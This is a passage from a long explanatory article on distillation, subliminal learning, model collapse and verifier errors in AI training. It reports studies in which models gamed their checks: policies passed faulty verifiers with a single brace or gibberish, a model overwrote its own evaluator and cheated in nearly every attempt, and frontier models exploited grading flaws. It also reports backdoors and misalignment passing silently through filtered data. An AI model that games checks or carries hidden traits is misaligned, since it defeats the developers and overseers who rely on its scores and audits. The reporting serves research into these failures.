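The two models also need to divide text into tokens the same way. Lambert says this is partly why on-policy distillation works so well within a company's own family of models.

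### Several teachers for one student

Many developers in 2026 train specialist models separately and then merge them by on-policy distillation. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialist teachers, with each prompt going to exactly one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and multi-step tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Large companies benefit because many teams can work on their own specialists at the same time.

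*Motif 3* (2026) describes using seven specialist models to teach a student. In the final stage, the developers switched off the verifiers, so the specialists' probabilities were the only training signal. Any labels and test results that had shaped the specialists reached the student only through those probabilities, and a list of the student's own training data wouldn't include those labels and results.

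A model can be its own teacher. For Composer 2.5, Cursor had a judge look for common bugs in the model's work and insert a hint where it found one. The model then learned to continue without the hint as it would have with the hint.

### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up traits that nobody can find in its training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in April 2026.

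1. The researchers take a model and tell it, in its standing instructions, that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about owls. This is the student.
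5. They ask the student, in many different wordings, for its favourite animal.

When a GPT-4.1 teacher had a favourite animal or tree, GPT-4.1 students trained on numbers it generated named the same favourite more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). In the main control, a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite gave that answer 12% of the time, so training on numbers wasn't enough by itself to produce the preference.

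The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code. In a more worrying version, the teacher had been fine-tuned on insecure code and was misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful answers. It wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was harmless and led to the correct solution. Students trained on this reasoning still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers didn't. Number sequences passed on misalignment too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, one student recommended murdering him in his sleep.

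Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed signs of the trait. They read many examples themselves, asked language models to classify the data, and showed the data to a model as examples in its prompt. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

Changing the student gave stronger evidence that the signal wasn't in the meaning of the text. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had meant "owl", a different model should have been able to learn from them too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, and the researchers think this is because both came from the same earlier checkpoint, or saved version of a model.

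### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the teacher and student start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. Zhang and Chen give a short version of the argument in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026).

Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and Δ the change that gave the teacher its trait. Small changes in parameters change a model's outputs roughly in proportion, so on any given prompts the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ. The matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

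δ = η JᵀJΔ,

where η is a small step size. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖².

Because a square can't be negative, the student's step points at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change has no effect on these outputs. The prompts affect only J, so the argument works for numbers, code or random noise.

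A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how a student can inherit a preference from its teacher. The model's preference for owls is a, and its output is a + b. Teacher and student both start with a and b at 0. Setting the teacher's a to 1 gives it a preference for owls and changes its output to 1. When the student is trained to match that output, gradient descent raises its a and b equally until each is 0.5 and their sum is 1. The student's preference for owls has risen from 0 to 0.5, although its training didn't involve owls. In a different model, whose output is b − a, learning to produce the same number would lower the preference to −0.5.

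The theorem covers a single training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) studied training over many steps in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student, which had the same starting parameters as the teacher, learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% by chance.

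At 78% of the steps, the student's update pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The average cosine was only 0.0075, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. When the researchers removed that component from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. A developer could use this remedy only if it already knew which trait to remove and could measure it.

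Zhang and Chen found that if the teacher moves too far from the starting point, the approximation behind the proof no longer holds and the student inherits less.

### How robust is the effect?

The sharpest criticism came in June 2026 from Nief, Fu and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by leaving its weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them. The rank of the correction sets how many independent directions it can take. Nief and colleagues found that traits transferred best at intermediate ranks, and did not transfer at all when they trained every weight in the model.

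The effect also depended on the prompt. One student, trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt included the standing instructions from its training. Without them, it did so in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

In November, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected the main claim. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, or size of training step, for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. When the rate was tuned for each rank, students trained at the lowest rank picked up the most from the teacher. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 correction named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with every weight trained. But with 500,000 different sequences, the fully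 trained student also acquired the preference strongly.

Repeating a small dataset many times didn't have the same effect as adding new examples. Feng and colleagues reported each student model's result at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their percentages are closer to a worst case than an average. But a large developer that trains all of a model's weights on a lot of synthetic data can't assume it is safe from this transfer.

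A student can inherit a preference from a teacher with a different base model, but this happens less often and the effect is weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small models that differ in only one or two respects, such as their starting weights. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, and the median rise among them was 0.8 points. When the teacher and student had different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

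In the same study, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In the Pythia model family, 40–92% of the effect survived. In OLMo, another family, 5–36% did, so number frequencies can't fully explain the effect.

Other researchers have proposed that the signal is in the few tokens where teachers with different traits would write differently, or that the student learns a single internal direction that has much the same effect as the teacher's instructions. No explanation yet covers every result. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in eight new kinds of task, but when the task was writing summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely and one for giraffes did not transfer at all.

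A teacher model can also pass on a preference through ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), teachers faithfully paraphrased existing text. Training on the paraphrases raised students' preference for the teacher's favourite animal by up to 19 points, even when the text was negative about that animal.

Favourite animals are simple traits, which the original researchers acknowledged as a limitation. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. Another teacher had a backdoor, a hidden rule that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained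 only on numbers generated by that teacher answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names.

A third teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. After training on numbers it generated, students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

Some of these results required favourable conditions. One student partly learned to predict a random mathematical function, but only when trained to match the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. When trained on the teacher's written text, it learned the format of the answers but nothing about the function. The study shows that complex traits can pass from teacher to student in this way, but it provides little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary training.

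### When the teacher only scores

In on-policy distillation, the student never sees the teacher's text, so the method might seem safer. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this with a deliberately misaligned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The misaligned model gave harmful but coherent answers to 83.3% of test prompts, compared with 6.7% for the original. The researchers then trained copies of the original on harmless prompts, with the misaligned model as the teacher.

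| Training method | Harmful answers by the student |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 57.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% |
| Matching the teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% |

For the first and third methods, the researchers had filtered out harmful text before training. In another test, they filtered the student's own answers during on-policy distillation, which made no difference after equally long training. When the prompts were mathematics problems, all three methods passed on much less, with rates of about 25–32%.

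The text and the teacher have separate effects. In one test with another model, Qwen3-14B, the teacher had learned to give bad medical tutoring, while the text came from a model that had learned to write bad summaries about sport. The student gave harmful answers 51.7% of the time, compared with 52.8% when the tutoring model also wrote the text. When the two models swapped roles, the rate was 12.8%. A record that names only the author of each answer would therefore omit the teacher, which had the larger effect here.

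A judge gives one number for a whole answer, which carries even less information than a teacher's probabilities. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had two small student models write made-up syllables or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored what they wrote. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preferences moved detectably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%, and the students' choices often didn't change.

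In these tests, the judge was a copy of the student's base model, and its score was the probability it gave to the text. This reveals more than a mark out of ten. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of another model family. For ordinary AI feedback, the visible biases described earlier are a much bigger concern.

### What reading the data can't reveal

In the owl experiment, the training set and the control set are both lists of numbers in the right format. They differ because of one sentence in the teacher's instructions, which appears in neither dataset. Without a record of how the files were made, an auditor would have to guess which is which. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reported that the researchers drew a similar conclusion in *Nature*, writing that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and training data as well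 as behaviour.

For distilled data, a useful record would therefore include the teacher's exact version, its instructions and any fine-tuning it had received. It would also include the checkpoint the student started from, because the same file can harm one model but not another. A company name or the label "synthetic" is too vague.

A record like this helps only if someone knows, or later finds out, what was wrong with the teacher. Statistical tests may eventually find some hidden traits without such a record. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that, for one method of biasing a teacher, the updates that the data would cause in a model were correlated with the bias. A developer that suspects a teacher can already take the simpler precaution of using one from an unrelated family, which should greatly weaken the hidden signal but won't remove anything the text openly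 says.

### Does training on synthetic data make models collapse?

Subliminal learning happens in a single round and need not make a model less capable, whereas model collapse is a gradual loss of quality over many rounds, as each model learns from the previous one's output. Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known in 2024. As *Context Collapse* (2026) explains, they distinguished an early stage, in which rare content disappears, from a late stage, in which the output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data.

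Rare content is lost first because of chance. Suppose 1% of human texts use some regional word, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 100 texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the successor won't learn the word from them and can't pass it on. Over enough generations the same thing happens to many words, facts and styles, and each model's own mistakes add to the losses.

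Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that this depends on discarding the old data. If developers keep the original human texts and add synthetic ones to them, the regional word stays in the training set. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives theoretical support to both sides. It proves that, in a simple statistical model, collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data completely replaces real data, and finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

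According to *Context Collapse*, other theorists have shown that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This is compatible with the reply by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which concerns a different failure. Real data can prevent errors from growing without limit from one generation to the next, but a small amount of bad data still caps how much a model gains from a larger dataset.

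The ceiling should matter less if developers remove the bad data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a checked subset of synthetic data worked much better than training on the unchecked whole, and sometimes better than training on the full set of human-written examples.

Lambert now calls model collapse "an outdated worry", because developers mix in human data, use several teachers, remove duplicates and filter for quality. This seems right for catastrophic collapse. The 2026 models described here learned from synthetic data at most stages, but their developers didn't use the training method that causes collapse.

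A slow loss of variety is harder to rule out. A quality filter that favours conventional answers would speed it up, and so might the reversed KL objective, which lets a student drop some of its teacher's answers. Keeping human data in the mix also requires developers to know which data is human, which is getting harder now that some annotators secretly use language models.

### The dispute over unauthorised distillation

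Most of the distillation described so far takes place inside one company. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and more than 13 million by MiniMax, all in breach of its terms of service. The developers mainly targeted reasoning, coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

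DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but it is the most interesting for tracing feedback. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. It also had Claude write out reasoning that might have led to finished answers, which produces demonstrations of reasoning, and rewrite politically sensitive questions in a form that would pass censorship. A model trained only on Claude's grades could learn Claude's preferences even if its training data contained no text written by Claude. As with preference leakage, checking who wrote the training text would not reveal the connection.

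Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, but it published only a summary, so outsiders can't check the counts or tell how much the exchanges improved any model. Anthropic also has a commercial interest and used the post to argue for export controls on chips. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, found little sympathy for the company online. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic hadn't announced any lawsuit against the three companies when it made the accusation.

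Lichtenberg describes the accusation as part of a wider fight over who sets the industry's rules. American developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have pushed for tough enforcement against foreign competitors they accuse of copying, while defending their own large-scale data collection as fair use.

Anthropic objects that the three companies used Claude, without permission, to improve competing models. It calls the technique itself widely used and legitimate. It also says the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it published no measurement to support this.

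Anthropic's strongest safety argument is that models distilled in this way are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards, such as refusing to help with biological weapons, but it reports no test of this. Research on subliminal learning offers some indirect evidence. Askin and colleagues found that a well-behaved teacher could make a misaligned student safe again, even with prompts that had nothing to do with safety. But their teachers and students started from the same model, whereas Claude and DeepSeek's models presumably didn't, so any hidden transfer between them should be weak.

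Claude's caution would then reach the student mainly through refusals in the data, and a company that collects answers about coding will collect very few of those. Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible, at least for safeguards that the student's developer doesn't add itself. A researcher could test it by training two copies of the same base model on the same coding prompts, one with Claude's answers and one with answers from a model that has no safeguards, and comparing how often each refuses a dangerous request.

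## How much does automatic verification guarantee?

Teachers and judges can pass on preferences that no developer intended. A verifiable reward avoids this because it usually comes from a program, which gives the same result every time and takes very little compute to run. But the program checks only what it was written to check, so it can consistently give the wrong result.

### Learning from passes and fails

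*Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute's report on its Tülu 3 models, introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as a new final stage of post-training. Lambert calls this a small-scale run that people now see as a precursor of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which made the method popular in 2025. DeepSeek trained a related model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a strong base model, without demonstrations. Zhou explains in an O'Reilly article on post-training that the model learned to reason but also mixed English with Mandarin, which made it hard to use. Checking the final answer doesn't penalise mixing languages.

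DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has four steps.

1. The policy writes several answers to the same problem.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward r of 1 or 0.
3. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the answer's advantage: A = (r − group average) / (standard deviation of the group).
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A limit called clipping restricts how far each update can go.

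Suppose three of eight answers pass. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each passing answer has an advantage of 1.29 and each failing one −0.77. If only one passes, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to make tasks verifiable whenever they can, and to use a learned reward model only where a program can't judge correctness. It describes verifiable rewards as hard to game, but only when the program measures exactly what the developer wants.

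### Who wrote the answer key?

Verifiable rewards, which developers often describe as needing no human labels, still depend on someone to supply the problem and whatever the program checks the answer against. The program can then judge each answer without a human label.

| Verifier | What it checks against | Who may have written that |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | A reference answer | A textbook author, an annotator, a stronger model or the policy itself |
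| Unit tests | Expected behaviour of a program | The original programmers, an annotator or a model |
| Model-based verifier | A reference answer or a rubric | A person or a model, with another model interpreting it |
| Proof checker | A formal statement of the problem | A mathematician, or a model translating from ordinary language |

People and models both make mistakes when they write the tests and reference answers used for verification. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In the results it collects, 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a popular set of Python problems, were wrong, and 62% of a sample of database-query problems had annotation errors. When models were asked to repair weak tests for coding tasks, their new tests were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting even the reference solution.

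The policy's most common answer to a problem can also serve as the reference for checking its attempts. At the start of one training run, only 37% of these references were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the right answer is 15, and eight attempts give 12, 12, 12, 4, 7, 9, 20 and 31. The reference is 12, so three wrong answers earn a reward, but the other five correctly earn nothing. The rewards stay accurate only while the wrong answers are varied. In another run described by Gupta and Joshi, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within some 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising because the policy's attempts agreed more and more often.

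### A model of verifier errors

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a (its false-positive rate) and rejects a correct one with probability b (its false-negative rate). Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is then

a(1 − y) + (1 − b)y = a + (1 − a − b)y.

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, a wrong answer receives an average reward of 0.05 and a correct one 0.80. The difference is 0.75, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier.

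GRPO compares each reward with the group average. If the policy is right 40% of the time, the average is 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.35. A correct answer is therefore 0.45 above average and a wrong one 0.30 below. With a perfect verifier, the figures would be 0.60 and 0.40. The verifier's errors shrink both differences by a quarter, but training still pushes in the right direction. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation changes their size again but not their direction.

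Statisticians call 1 − a − b Youden's J. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), errors of this kind mostly slow training down when J is positive. When J is zero the policy stops learning, and when J is negative it gets worse, even if the developer adds more computing power. False positives tend to do more damage than false negatives at the same J. In a coding experiment with J at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

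The signal can be hard to detect on difficult problems. If the policy is right only 2% of the time, the example verifier accepts a correct answer in 1.6% of attempts and a wrong one in 4.9%, so three-quarters of the rewards go to wrong answers. A correct answer still earns more on average than a wrong one, but the policy needs many attempts before this difference outweighs chance.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on the mathematics test MATH-500, against 76% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J was still 0.4. The formula gives the average direction of the signal, and can't guarantee that a particular model will learn from it.

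### When one wrong answer always passes

The formula also assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass and all correct answers are equally likely to fail. Suppose the policy is still right 40% of the time, but 3% of its answers are a single opening brace. The verifier always accepts the brace and rejects every other wrong answer. Three of every 60 wrong answers pass, so a is still 0.05. With b unchanged at 0.20, the average reward is still 0.35, and an audit would measure the same error rates.

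| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Expected reward minus average, errors spread evenly | Expected reward minus average, only the brace passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Single brace | 3% | −0.30 | +0.65 |
| Any other wrong answer | 57% | −0.30 | −0.35 |

Training now favours the brace over a correct answer. When braces make up 80% of the output and correct answers 15%, the average reward has risen to 0.92. A correct answer earns only 0.80, so training makes it less likely.

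Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effects of such errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they could always compute the right answer. They added faults to the verifier and used it to train two small models, a Qwen model and an OLMo model from the Allen Institute. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. So did an extreme fault that made the verifier reject every correct answer in English. Under that fault, the Qwen model switched to Chinese, while the OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that kept the language detector from classifying its answers as English.

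Verifiers that accepted any answer containing a particular word did more harm. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and then usually did the sum properly, but accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python-like code and made up the output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%. With a perfect verifier, accuracy was 85.6%.

The outcome depended on how often the model used the rewarded pattern at the start and whether answers containing it tended to be correct. The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or too low stopped the model from improving beyond a certain point. A verifier that accepted errors in only one direction made fewer mistakes at first but led to a worse result, probably because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

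Using a perfect verifier on one training step in ten was enough to overcome most of the harm from faults that only limited the model's improvement, but preventing a collapse required using it on half the steps. Even then, the model usually kept producing the pattern that fooled the faulty verifier, alongside correct reasoning.

These were deliberate faults on a simple task. Real false positives can be harder for a policy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studied the incomplete tests that come with MBPP, a set of short programming problems. It reports that the gaps inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. The wrong programs that passed shared no trick that the policy could learn.

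### How often do real verifiers err?

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three checkers on four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of correct answers. This share fell to 78% on the hardest dataset, and was below 60% on general science questions. A checker may not recognise that 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, or that 3 hours is 180 minutes. The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from more capable models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

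Small choices in the checking software also affect which answers are accepted. Gupta and Joshi tested four configurations of widely used checkers on the same answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference, and report acceptance rates from 53.8% to 95.2%. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. Readers could not learn of these differences from a record marked only "checked automatically".

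Model-based verifiers can recognise more forms of a correct answer, but they tend to accept too many incorrect ones. The table applies the error model to three measurements from the same survey.

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on other data | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

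AceMath-7B-RM is an exception to the tendency to accept wrong answers, though it was tested on artificially corrupted ones. A developer therefore has to measure a verifier's errors rather than infer them from its type.

Many of the false positives are easy to trigger. When the "answer" was only a single symbol or an empty opening such as "Thought Process:", Llama-3-70B accepted it 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. All three models are old now, and newer judges may be harder to fool, but the models they grade during training are also better at finding weaknesses.

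During training, Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The policy's average score on mathematics tests peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the checker alone. They then fine-tuned the small model as a verifier, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. After about 450 training steps, however, the policy learned to pass by outputting a single character such as "{" or a long string of gibberish, and its reward rose sharply while its true accuracy fell.

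Another verifier, which gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning, didn't have this problem in the same kind of training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives an answer more opportunities to mislead the verifier. The original small model wasn't exploited in training either, although many of their direct attacks on it succeeded. They suspect that the policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness, so a training run without exploitation is limited evidence that a verifier is safe.

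A verifier's accuracy can also change without any deliberate attempt to trick it. When researchers had a verifier judge answers from increasingly strong models without a reference answer, the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17%, because better models make more convincing mistakes. Most audits would miss such a change because they use a fixed set of answers.

An inaccurate verifier can still be useful if the developer doesn't rely on its individual verdicts. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to summarise hospital stays. A verifier checked each claim against the patient's records, but even when it was fairly confident that the records contradicted a claim, it was right only 29% of the time. The researchers therefore compared whole summaries, keeping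 a pair only if one scored clearly better and both contained similar numbers of checkable claims. Without the second condition, the model could have learned to make fewer mistakes by saying less.

Training reduced the share of contradicted claims, but by less than the training verifier's results suggested. According to that verifier, the share fell from 10.7% to 1.9%. According to GPT-4o, which took no part in the training, it fell from 11.6% to 6.4%. In 100 blind comparisons, two researchers in the field preferred the new model's accuracy 56 times and the original's 18 times.

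### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software problems taken from real projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and must write a solution that passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI created this version in 2024 and had three experts independently review each problem. A second audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), found that many faulty tests had remained after the first review.

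OpenAI examined 138 benchmark problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. The rate may differ for the whole benchmark because OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, but these flawed problems alone make up 16% of the full set.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one particular implementation. One problem was to make a documentation tool read Python's type hints, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentioned that name, so a working solution that used a different one failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description hadn't requested. One description covered only a missing solution to an equation, but the tests came from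 a code change that had fixed three separate issues. Another 5.1% had other faults.

If a developer used such tests as a reward, these false negatives would be more harmful than those from a checker that rejects fractions. A policy can learn to write its answers in a different format, but it can't deduce an arbitrary function name from a description that doesn't contain it. It can pass only by guessing or by remembering the original code. OpenAI found signs of remembering in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter it knew from the project's release notes.

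Tests from the same benchmark can also be too lenient. In an audit cited by Gupta and Joshi, an automated attacker allowed repeated attempts found wrong solutions that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled problems. Even a set of 500 problems that experts had checked one by one contained both kinds of error, and coding environments that models write in bulk may get much less scrutiny.

### Why did random rewards improve some models?

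Under the error model, a policy can't learn anything useful from a random reward, because J is zero. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found an apparent exception. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
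| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model had often given | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Among the other models, OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and spurious rewards usually left Llama models unchanged or made them worse. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were newer than any of the models' training data, correct rewards also had a clear advantage for Qwen. The other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

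Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers and predict the output without running the code. Qwen did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards, and the answers with such code were much more likely to be correct. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

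Shao and colleagues attribute the ability of random rewards to strengthen a habit to clipping, which stops an update from raising or lowering a token's probability by more than a set proportion, say 20%. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. Above that, further rewards have no effect but penalties still do, so random rewards and penalties no longer cancel out and the token's probability tends to fall back. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach its upper limit, which would be 1.08, but it can drop below its lower limit, where penalties have no effect and rewards still do. On balance, clipping makes the model more likely to write what it was already likely to write. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave steady gains, and results rose or fell by chance from run to run.

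Another explanation, offered by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, is that Qwen had seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. When the researchers trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards improved it steadily. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

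They also found that Qwen scored much worse when its prompt used the official chat format, so part of the gain came from the model adapting to that format rather than improving at mathematics.

Later studies disagree about how much each explanation accounts for. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs inside the models that spurious rewards activated memorised answers in Qwen models, including the newer Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the evidence of contamination concerns only certain test sets. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it also found that the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain, which suggests that a model's initial strength matters. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues still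 name clipping as the mechanism but add that the gains need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

Clipping and memorisation may both be involved, since they explain different things. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes contamination research, which is about whether the model had memorised an answer, from reinforcement learning research, which is about how training changed the answer's probability. A random reward could make a model more likely to use its existing habits, and on an old benchmark one of those habits may be recalling the solution.

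A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a verifier works, though this doesn't make random rewards a good way to train a model. To test a verifier properly, a developer should compare it with a random reward, use problems written after the model's training data was collected, and try more than one family of models. Studies often skip the last check. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

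### Tampering with the verifier

Sometimes the model being trained can change the verifier itself. A coding agent, for instance, may be allowed to edit its test files, and rewriting a test can be easier than fixing the program. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Microsoft's small model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated it. By the end, the model cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

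In such experiments, early attempts to cheat sometimes failed and became less common, but cheating later returned and succeeded, especially when the policy earned few rewards honestly. A developer who looked only at the middle of the run might have concluded that the problem was gone. The researchers identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied shortcuts, and gave less credit to attempts that showed it strongly. This reduced cheating to 24.9% and raised the share of solved problems to 12.0%, though both results were still poor.

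A model may also learn to cheat from its demonstrations. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned six models on a teacher's solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without the demonstrations, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their real performance stopped improving but did not collapse. The numbers are too small to show that the demonstrations made cheating more common, but cheating did more damage in the models trained on them. The researchers could remove the inherited cheating by keeping only solutions that really solved the problem. Keeping every solution that passed the tests wasn't enough, because the cheating solutions had passed too.

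Larger models cheat as well, though usually less often. Thirteen frontier models working with software tools exploited flaws in the grading at rates ranging from zero to 22.3%. Closing loopholes in the environment reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. A useful provenance record for such rewards would therefore include the exact version of the tests and which files the model could change.

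### What a proof checker certifies

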